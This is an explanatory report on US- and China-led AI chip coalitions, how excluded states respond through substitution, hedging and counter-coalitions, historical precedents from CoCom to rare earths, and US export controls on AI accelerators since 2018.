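# How excluded states respond to exclusive AI clubs: substitution, hedging and counter-coalitions

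## AI clubs and the choices open to a state outside them

By late 2026, two groups of states had formed around access to artificial intelligence (AI), one led by the United States and the other by China. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains, in December 2025 with six partners: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts in Shanghai, had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In August, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) named Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both.

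Access matters because advanced AI depends on physical goods that few firms can make. Companies train and run their models on specialised chips called AI accelerators, and the largest projects need many thousands of them at once. The computing power these chips provide is called compute. In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for exports of advanced accelerators to China, and it has since widened the rules. Such rules are export controls, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations or users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training draws a great deal of power in one place; quantifiable, because engineers can count operations; and excludable, because a government can keep the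 chips from some buyers while others go on using them.

### Clubs and degrees of exclusion

An exclusive AI club is a group of states that shares AI chips, computing power, models or supply chains among its members and withholds them from others. Pax Silica fits this definition only in combination with US export law. Its declaration is non-binding, and The Jerusalem Post described the benefit of membership as access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The US Commerce Department has the power to stop chip shipments, and had it before the coalition existed. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a forecast by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia from the time of the launch, linked membership to export law by suggesting that members could expect advanced chips and some relief from export controls. WAICO is a counter-coalition, a group that excluded or dissatisfied states form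 as an alternative to the club.

An excluded state lacks some or all of the club's benefits, so exclusion is a matter of degree. China, Russia and Iran cannot join by signing an agreement, and US rules deny them the best accelerators and the machines for making such chips. Even so, the US government has at times licensed older or weaker accelerators for sale to Chinese buyers.

Other states may enter on conditions, some of them political. The State Department has drafted a letter under which states that sign the Pax Silica declaration could not belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", a phrase that plainly covers WAICO. Conditions can also concern what a state does with its chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a treaty modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could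 import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI.

The club has neither barred nor courted many other states. Well over 100 of the 193 members of the United Nations had signed neither the Pax Silica declaration nor the looser accompanying statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries had joined by August. A few may have turned down an invitation. Most non-signatories are held back less by the need for a licence than by a lack of money and electricity and the wait for chips. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only contributors to rank capacity-building first in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Most other groups ranked safety first.

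### The supply chain and its chokepoints

What a club can withhold depends on which steps of the supply chain its members control. The AI supply chain has an unusual number of chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Belfield compares it with the trade in nuclear goods, where each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chain have between one and three.

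The chain begins with chip design. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators. AMD, Google and Amazon, also American, design others, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. They all design their chips with specialised software, most of which comes from firms based in the United States. The US government can therefore withhold both finished chips and the software used to design rivals.

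A lithography machine uses light to project a chip's circuit pattern onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. The American controls extend to these machines, as Ansari notes. But the controls also need Dutch cooperation, because ASML exports under Dutch licences. This gives Europe some leverage, but *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, finds that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

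Chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators, including Nvidia's, and only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States come near its technical level. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, uses older lithography machines. The club withholds manufacturing as a service through US law. TSMC's factories run on American equipment, so the US government can legally restrict what they make for Chinese customers.

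An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A country that can design and fabricate a good processor still cannot make a competitive accelerator without this memory. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make almost all of it. The US government restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

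The finished chips go into data centres. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. A state without such machines can rent time on someone else's, so excluding it at this step means refusing to rent to it, and US officials have proposed rules to do this. Few states could build their own. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a single large training run might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

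A developer that runs its model on its own machines can block access from any country, and for a time in 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to models in this way. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can take the copies back. Chinese companies supply many of the strongest open-weight models, though The Jerusalem Post reported that in the summer of 2026 the Chinese government was also considering limits on foreign access to some leading models.

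The United States and its partners thus have the most control over the middle of the supply chain, from lithography to memory. They have less control over the end of the chain, where Chinese models circulate freely, and over its raw materials, because chips require critical minerals over which China has near-monopolies.

### Six responses

A state outside an AI club can accept the club's terms, find substitutes, circumvent the club's restrictions, retaliate, hedge or join a counter-coalition. Most states combine several of these because each has different drawbacks.

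Accepting the terms is quick and costs little money. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica at a two-day summit in June 2026. But the state gives up some freedom of action, and it may have to give up more after it has signed. Jacob Helberg, the US official who designed Pax Silica, said in January 2026 that he did not want a "purity test" on dealings with China, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August his department had drafted the letter telling partners to choose. This course is open only to a state that the club wants, usually for its minerals, factories or ports.

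Substitution means replacing what the club withholds, either with domestic products or with those of another supplier. Building domestic products can be far slower and more expensive. A single advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and ASML worked on extreme ultraviolet light for about two decades before its machines entered mass production. China can attempt to rebuild the whole chain, and a rich bloc such as the European Union could perhaps rebuild parts of it. Any state with some hardware can switch to another supplier's model within days. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected "good enough" and cheaper Chinese products to become the default in many countries, especially poorer ones. It noted that the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had become the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release.

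A state with less patience may turn to circumvention, which means obtaining restricted goods or services by smuggling or through legal gaps. This takes weeks or months. Buyers pay a mark-up, get no support from the manufacturer and risk losing the supply overnight. Almost any state with money and trading companies can get some chips this way, though it is hard to equip a whole industry through middlemen. Export controls prevent this only if officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Meters built into the chips might help, but the estimates Ansari cites are 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so they would not be widely used for five and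 a half to eight years.

Very few states can retaliate, because doing so requires controlling a chokepoint. China has used its hold over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that President Donald Trump began in 2025. A government can restrict exports within days, but it loses income and gives its customers a reason to look for other mines and refineries. Pax Silica is partly an effort to find these alternatives.

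Hedging means keeping working ties with rival suppliers or blocs to avoid depending on either. A state can start at once, because it needs no new factories and need only be willing to maintain two sets of contracts, technical systems and diplomatic relationships. Hedging suits states that both sides are courting. One motive is doubt about the United States as a supplier. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer asks whether governments want to bet on Trump policies that "might not have staying power". How long a state can hedge depends largely on others, since either bloc can demand exclusivity.

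Joining a counter-coalition costs most members little because one large member pays most of the expense, but setting one up is slow. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, together with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Iran, Sudan, Togo, Brunei and Viet Nam followed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. No member ratified the agreement until China voted to do so on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). What a member gains depends on what China is able and willing to supply.

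### Leverage and the outside option

A state's outside option is the best outcome it can get without joining the club or accepting its terms. The club's leverage is whatever concessions it can get in exchange for access, and this leverage shrinks as the state's outside option improves.

Renting a flat works in much the same way. Suppose the only other vacant flat in town is as good as the tenant's own and costs 1,000 euros a month. The landlord can raise the rent to almost 1,000 before the tenant leaves. Then a new block opens with smaller flats at 700 euros, and the tenant would pay an extra 100 euros a month to keep the larger flat. The landlord can now charge at most about 800 euros, 200 less than before, even though the new flats are worse and nobody has moved.

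Chinese chips and models can reduce American leverage in the same way, even if they are not as good as the American ones and no one has switched to them yet. Carrying out a threat also differs from making one, because a landlord who evicts the tenant loses the tenant's rent and sends the new block a customer.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that exclusion makes access more valuable. Belfield estimates that the compute behind OpenAI's models grew 10,000-fold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and considers another such jump possible by 2030. If progress keeps depending on compute, a state without the best chips falls further behind every year and should offer more and more to be let in. All four institutions that Belfield proposes rely on this argument, because access to chips is a key reason for states to take part. Belfield also says that some developments would weaken the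 argument, including better algorithms and methods for training a model across many scattered sites.

The opposing prediction is that exclusion gives outsiders a reason to build an alternative and customers to sell it to. A Chinese chip designer that could not compete with Nvidia in an open market gains buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips, and their money pays for a better chip. Once that chip is good enough to export, it gives every other state a better alternative to the club, including states the club never meant to exclude. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US secretary of commerce, expects something similar for models. He predicts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world will "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in promoting this view, and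 Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) dismisses a November pact between the United States and nine Pax Silica participants as the work of an "exclusive small circle".

Membership figures cannot settle the question, because both groupings grew. Pax Silica went from 7 signatories to 25 in its first eight months, and WAICO from 29 to 38 in its first four. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reported that India signed the November pact, but signing a declaration requires little of a government. Better evidence would be what states give up in return for chips, and whether the gap between the club's products and the alternatives widens or narrows. The answer may also vary along the supply chain and over time, since a monopoly on lithography machines can last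 for decades while a lead in models may last months. Ansari warns that the period of such concentrated chip manufacturing is already coming to an end.

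## 1949 to 2018: what earlier technology exclusions produced

Governments withheld computers, satellites and reactor fuel from other states long before they withheld AI chips, and enough time has passed to see the results. For most of these cases, the evidence consists of dates, market shares and the judgement of officials and historians, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the exclusion. Only the rare-earth episode of 2010 has been the subject of a careful statistical study.

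### CoCom and the Soviet copies of IBM

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and most NATO states belonged. The members never signed a treaty, but their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. The lists included computers from 1958 onward, and the committee operated until 1994.

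Soviet engineers could design good computers. Their BESM-6 came close to the Western state of the art, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of computing in the Soviet bloc. In 1969 the Soviet Union and five East European allies settled on copying IBM's System/360, the American mainframe line of 1964. They called their series Ryad and hoped to have 35,000 machines running by 1980. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) explained the choice mainly as a way to avoid risk, because the design had already succeeded and a great deal of software existed for it. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010) argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy. But a government that wanted a proven design for mass production might have picked IBM's even without those controls.

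The first Ryad prototypes appeared in 1971, about seven years after the IBM machines they copied, and the CIA put the bloc roughly seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, forecasting that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Soviet microelectronics were weak, as were maintenance and software support. The copies also varied in how well they ran IBM software. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on an East German model, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on a Soviet model failed.

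The Soviet Union also stole and smuggled foreign technology on a large scale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that about a thousand KGB agents were collecting it by the early 1980s. The US Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade.

The best-known diversion, described in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014), began when a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached a small Japanese trading company. In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million that could shape ship propellers along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers and software to control them. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes, so the companies told their governments that these had two. The machines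 went to Leningrad, where they cut smoother, and therefore quieter, submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which shows how little anyone knew about it. Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that one estimate, $30 billion, rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. According to a US government paper in the CIA's archive, Japan and Norway tightened their controls afterwards.

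The Soviet Union obtained a lot of Western technology despite export controls, but used it badly and did not catch up. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, often bidding against each other. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper. But DeHaemer, who organised an American panel that visited Russian and Ukrainian undersea laboratories after the Soviet collapse, reported that scientists with very limited computers had learned to write extremely efficient code.

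Historians disagree about how much the embargo achieved. Galeev and Sastry argue that it worked despite weak enforcement. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, and the official who ran the Pentagon's controls estimated in 1978 that they contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. But a 1986 CIA report, which put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind, called the controls only "possibly" a cause. According to a Hoover Institution summary, even studies designed to detect an effect found no substantial evidence of a large one. The embargo slowed Soviet progress, but that progress was already slow for other reasons, and the effects are very hard to separate.

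Soviet substitutes for Western computers won no share of Western markets, so they never gave third countries an alternative to Western suppliers. The embargo hurt the United States largely through repeated quarrels with its allies over Washington's attempts to apply its rules to European and Japanese firms.

### Satellites without American parts

In the 1990s American companies could send satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets if they had a presidential waiver. One of these rockets failed in 1996 with an American-built satellite on board. Two US manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China find the causes of this and an earlier failure, and many in Congress feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles. A 1998 law returned commercial satellites to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons, starting in 1999. In practice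 this kept any satellite with American components out of China, even for launch. Buyers in friendly countries also had to wait for State Department licences.

Chinese operators immediately turned to other suppliers. They ordered at least six satellites from European and Israeli companies and none that fell under the US rules, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. China also developed its own large satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without American parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005, six years after the rules took effect.

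Some of the customers who left American suppliers had no dispute with the United States. Arabsat, the Arab states' satellite operator, passed over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada also turned to a European manufacturer. An executive of the components supplier Com Dev said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that his company had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because the delays were "unacceptable".

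The American share of the world market fell, but the published figures differ widely. Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* repeats the manufacturers' complaint. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) takes its early figures from a study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory and adds later ones.

| Source | US share before the rules | US share afterwards | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
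| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% | none given |
| Time | 80% | 41% | none given |
| Merton | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) | about 50% |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 69% (2013) |

Estimates of lost sales vary just as much. The Air Force study put them at $2.35 billion for 2003 to 2006. The industry's trade association, which was then lobbying for looser rules, claimed $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012).

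Hoffner doubts that the rules caused most of the decline. The telecommunications industry crashed in the same years, and several American satellite ventures went bankrupt. The statistics also count a satellite's value in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites in the "before" figures were sold under an earlier period of arms-export rules. His best evidence is that the American share recovered to 69 per cent in 2013, a year before the government took commercial satellites off the weapons list again.

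There were also fewer ITAR-free satellites than their fame suggests. A SpaceNews report counted five, three of them for Chinese customers. A State Department investigation later found that the best-selling model had contained American parts all along, because suppliers had neglected to get licences. Customers who wanted to avoid American technology had therefore been relying on it without knowing. By 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the line.

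Hoffner's case is strong for the world market but weaker for China, whose operators stopped buying satellites subject to US export controls in 1999. They did not return after the 2014 reform, because Congress insisted on keeping the embargo on China. The United States permanently lost its influence over these operators and lost some of its business with other customers for about a decade.

### Galileo and BeiDou

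The European Union began planning its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, to avoid depending on the American Global Positioning System (GPS). In October 2003 China signed an agreement with the EU to take part, and a year later it joined the body managing the project's development. According to a statement carried by Times Higher Education, China committed €200 million, with €70 million for development and €130 million for deployment.

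China never became a full partner in Galileo. The EU reserved the system's encrypted signal for European governments, and when an EU agency took over management in 2007, China had no seat on it. A representative of the Chinese space industry in Europe told Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* that the Chinese had been invited and then "uninvited".

China had launched the first test satellite for BeiDou, its own navigation system, in 2000, so this rebuff did not create the system. While Chinese staff were still working on Galileo in Brussels, the head of the project told SpaceNews that he had asked China about its plans for BeiDou and was told that BeiDou was military and Galileo commercial. At the same meeting, a Chinese legislator openly described an independent system as a national goal. The exclusion probably removed a reason for China to develop BeiDou slowly. *E.U.-China Partnership on the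 Galileo Satellite System* describes how, within four years of the agreement, China was developing a second generation of BeiDou while Galileo was held up by disputes among its contractors.

BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020, two decades after its first test satellite. Galileo began initial service in 2016. China had gone from a paying partner in Galileo to a competitor, and Europe also had to negotiate with it over radio frequencies. Other states benefited from the duplication. The open signals are free and an ordinary phone can use several systems at once, so a government can hedge in satellite navigation at almost no cost.

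### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. A US law of 1978 made exports conditional on international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors.

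Indian engineers finished a power reactor in Rajasthan that Canada had left incomplete, and it entered service in 1981, seven years after India's 1974 nuclear test. They then built a series of small reactors of the same type and, by 2005, a larger one. France, China and Russia at different times supplied fuel for an American-built plant at Tarapur. India also turned to building its own supercomputers after the United States offered it a less powerful Cray than it had requested in the 1980s. The government set up a centre for this, which produced a machine in 1991 using British processors.

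However, independence limited India's nuclear power, which after three decades supplied only about 3 per cent of the country's electricity. India had little good uranium ore, and by 2008 its reactors were running at around half their capacity for lack of fuel.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, pressed by the United States, granted India a waiver from its export rules. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. It kept the other eight and its weapons program outside inspection, and still did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's fuel shortage shows that the suppliers still had leverage 34 years after its 1974 nuclear test, and they used it to obtain the inspections. But they could no longer get full inspection, because India had built its own reactors and weapons. The group's aims had also changed, because Washington now saw India as a partner against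 China. India has been able to buy uranium abroad since then, but it is still not a member of the group. China has been the main opponent of its application.

### Rare earths in 2010

In the case of rare earths, China was the excluder. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, batteries, catalysts and electronics. In 2009 China mined about 98 per cent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, citing pollution and illegal mining. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China then reportedly halted rare earth shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element.

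Mines and plants outside China were slow to add supply. An Australian company's processing plant in Malaysia started up in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, soon closed in a bankruptcy and did not restart until 2018, with a Chinese company among its shareholders. The United States, Japan, the EU and Canada took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They won in 2014, and China removed the quotas in 2015.

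The faster response came from the companies that used rare earths. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured it with patents. They first calculated how exposed each manufacturing industry was:

exposure = sum over elements of (amount needed × difficulty of replacing it)

The amount of rare earths includes what an industry's suppliers need, and the difficulty of replacing them runs from 0 for an element with perfect substitutes to 100 for one with none. The economists then used a language model to identify patents that saved or replaced rare earths, and compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, with the largest gains in Europe and Japan. Chinese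 industries, which still had plentiful supplies, showed no clear change. In one patent, a South Korean company redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets, citing the recent price rise.

The elasticity of substitution explains why a shortage can help the industries that depend most on the scarce material. It measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If it is below one, firms cannot cut their use of the scarce input as fast as its price rises, so the input takes up more of their costs and inventing a way to use less of it becomes more profitable. Alfaro and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.77 for transport equipment, which relies heavily on rare earths, and 1.39 for textiles, which hardly use them.

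They also built a model of world trade to estimate the overall cost. With technology held fixed, the restrictions would have lowered GDP outside China by 0.041 to 0.076 per cent, depending on the region. When the model allowed for innovation, the loss was 0.013 to 0.029 per cent, and China's gain shrank from about 0.15 to 0.056 per cent. These figures deserve some caution because the economists tuned the strength of innovation in the model to match their patent result, so the model cannot independently confirm that result. The export result shows only that exposed industries did better than others in the same country. In the model, the rest of the world still ended up slightly poorer.

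Since the episode, China's share of rare earth mining has fallen to about 60 per cent, but it still does about 90 per cent of the processing. The surge in patents faded after 2015, when supplies returned and there was less reason to avoid rare earths. This left China able to restrict them again in 2025. An excluder that lifts its restrictions before alternatives are ready may keep more leverage than one that waits until they are.

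### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

A state can also belong to an institution but have too little say in it. By 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy, but its share of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank was far below its share of the world economy. An American traditionally heads the World Bank, and a Japanese official traditionally heads the Asian Development Bank. Governments agreed in 2010 to give China and other emerging economies a larger share of the IMF, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

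In October 2013 China proposed a bank of its own, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and planned capital of $100 billion. China held a little over a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. The United States had urged its allies to stay out, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join. Germany, France and Italy followed within days, and South Korea and Australia soon after. Of the largest US allies, only Japan and Canada did not join at the start, and Canada joined later.

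The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane had described this kind of move in their article *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). The term covers cases in which dissatisfied states or other actors challenge an existing international institution through another one, instead of just leaving or acting alone. In what Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, the challengers turn to a body that already exists, as developing countries did when they took disputes over drug patents from the WTO to the World Health Organization. In competitive regime creation, the challengers found a new body with different rules. The Chinese bank is an example of this, as is WAICO a decade later. In Morse and Keohane's account, dissatisfied members usually try to reform the old institution first, and they have more influence there if they can credibly threaten to go elsewhere.

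The new bank adopted many of the World Bank's practices and worked with the World Bank to finance many of its own early projects. It did not displace the older institutions. China gained a leading position that those institutions had denied it, and the European members gained a say in how the new bank was run. The American campaign failed largely because countries gave up little by joining. They could borrow from or invest in both banks, and Washington offered them nothing in return for staying out.

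### What separates the cases

Recovery was quickest where another supplier already sold the product. Chinese satellite operators could turn to European and Israeli manufacturers, and India could get fuel for Tarapur elsewhere. Nearly all the leading computer makers were in CoCom countries, so the Soviet Union had to copy and steal the technology. Users of rare earths also had no other large supplier, but they could redesign their products to need less of them, which was quicker than opening a mine.

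A late substitute is worth much more when the technology changes slowly. A power reactor designed in the 1960s still generates electricity, and a navigation signal introduced 25 years after GPS can be just as useful. Computers improved so fast that by the time Soviet engineers finished copying a Western machine, the West had replaced it.

Building a substitute also took a large state, or in Europe's case a group of them. China and India could fund programmes for decades before seeing much return. Smaller countries built nothing comparable, but some gained more suppliers to choose from. Nigeria and Venezuela bought Chinese satellites that China might have developed more slowly if it had been free to buy American ones.

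Advanced AI chips, like computers in the CoCom years, improve quickly and can be made in only a few countries, which favours the excluder. But China is very different from the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno stress that Chinese companies absorb foreign technology and improve on it, which Soviet companies seldom did. Galeev and Sastry add that China has export customers and can retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

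## From 2018: chip controls on China, stockpiling and smuggling

### From single companies to a whole country

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years. ZTE had admitted a year earlier to selling American technology to Iran, and the department found that it had then lied about disciplining the staff responsible. Because ZTE relied on American chips, it stopped its main operations within a month. It had almost no alternative to meeting American demands, so it paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors to get the ban lifted in July.

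Huawei was larger and harder to cut off. In May 2019 the department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. But the listing mostly affected goods shipped from the United States, so TSMC in Taiwan kept making the chips Huawei designed. In May and August 2020 the department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

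The rule of 7 October 2022 covered all of China. Besides advanced accelerators, it required licences for American machines going to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help those factories. The rule defined an advanced accelerator by two measurements, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits:

- trillions of operations per second × bits per operation: 4,800 or more
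- speed of the link to other chips: 600 gigabytes per second or more

Nvidia's A100, then the most widely used accelerator, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The limits were therefore just low enough to cover the chip.

Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed limit was meant to widen the lead by itself as chips outside China improved. Nvidia's best data-centre chips have doubled their 16-bit speed every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a chip at the limit would have about a quarter of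 the best chip's speed after three years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, warned that more and more products would exceed a fixed limit, giving smugglers more to divert.

American officials also expected allies to join the controls, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to do so in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect that July. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are one generation behind its extreme ultraviolet machines. If the two governments had not joined, Chinese factories could have replaced many American machines with Japanese and Dutch ones, much as Chinese satellite operators had turned to European manufacturers after 1999.

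### Chips designed to fit the rules

When an export threshold is published, chip designers know exactly which products they can still sell. About a month after the October 2022 rule, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with a slower link to other chips. The rule covered only chips that reached its limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed, so the A800 could keep the A100's full arithmetic speed. The H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same kind of change, could also be sold even though its arithmetic speed was more than three times the limit.

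A slow link between chips is a handicap when thousands of them train a model together, because they constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly compensate by having the chips calculate while data travel. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the link test. It kept the 4,800 limit on speed, now called total processing performance, and added a second measurement:

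performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density test was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips that each stayed under the speed limit. The revision also excluded many states that had no part in the dispute. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly to prevent resale to China.

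Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just outside the lower tiers of the new rule. Those tiers covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's performance of 2,368 was just below the first tier's minimum, and its density of about 2.9 was just below the second's.

| Chip | Based on | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Link (gigabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Rule that stopped sales |
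|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 312, unchanged | 400, down from 600 | 80, unchanged | October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 | 989, unchanged | 400, down from 900 | 80, unchanged | October 2023 |
| H20 | H100 | 148, down from 989 | 900, unchanged | 96, up from 80 | April 2025 |

The H20 had 85 per cent less arithmetic speed than the H100, which made it poor for training. But a language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, so it was good at running trained models.

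In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a cut-off and it enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The US government took another 16 months to control the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, with about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. The Trump administration reversed the ban in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

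Tighter thresholds made each new workaround chip worse. The A800 lost a third of its link speed, and the H20 lost most of its computing power. But the limits changed with American politics as well as with technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips, and calculate that the loosening proposed around the start of 2026 would cut it to 3.54-fold.

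### Buying ahead of the deadlines

Governments take months to draft export controls and negotiate them with allies. News of the plans usually leaks, and buyers use the time to stockpile. Huawei's inventories reached 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion) at the end of 2019, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. When the US Commerce Department tightened the rules in May 2020, it gave manufacturers 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

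Press reports from August 2023 said Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of accelerators for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule stopped much of the 2024 deliveries. In the first quarter of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, many of which Nvidia could not deliver before the April ban.

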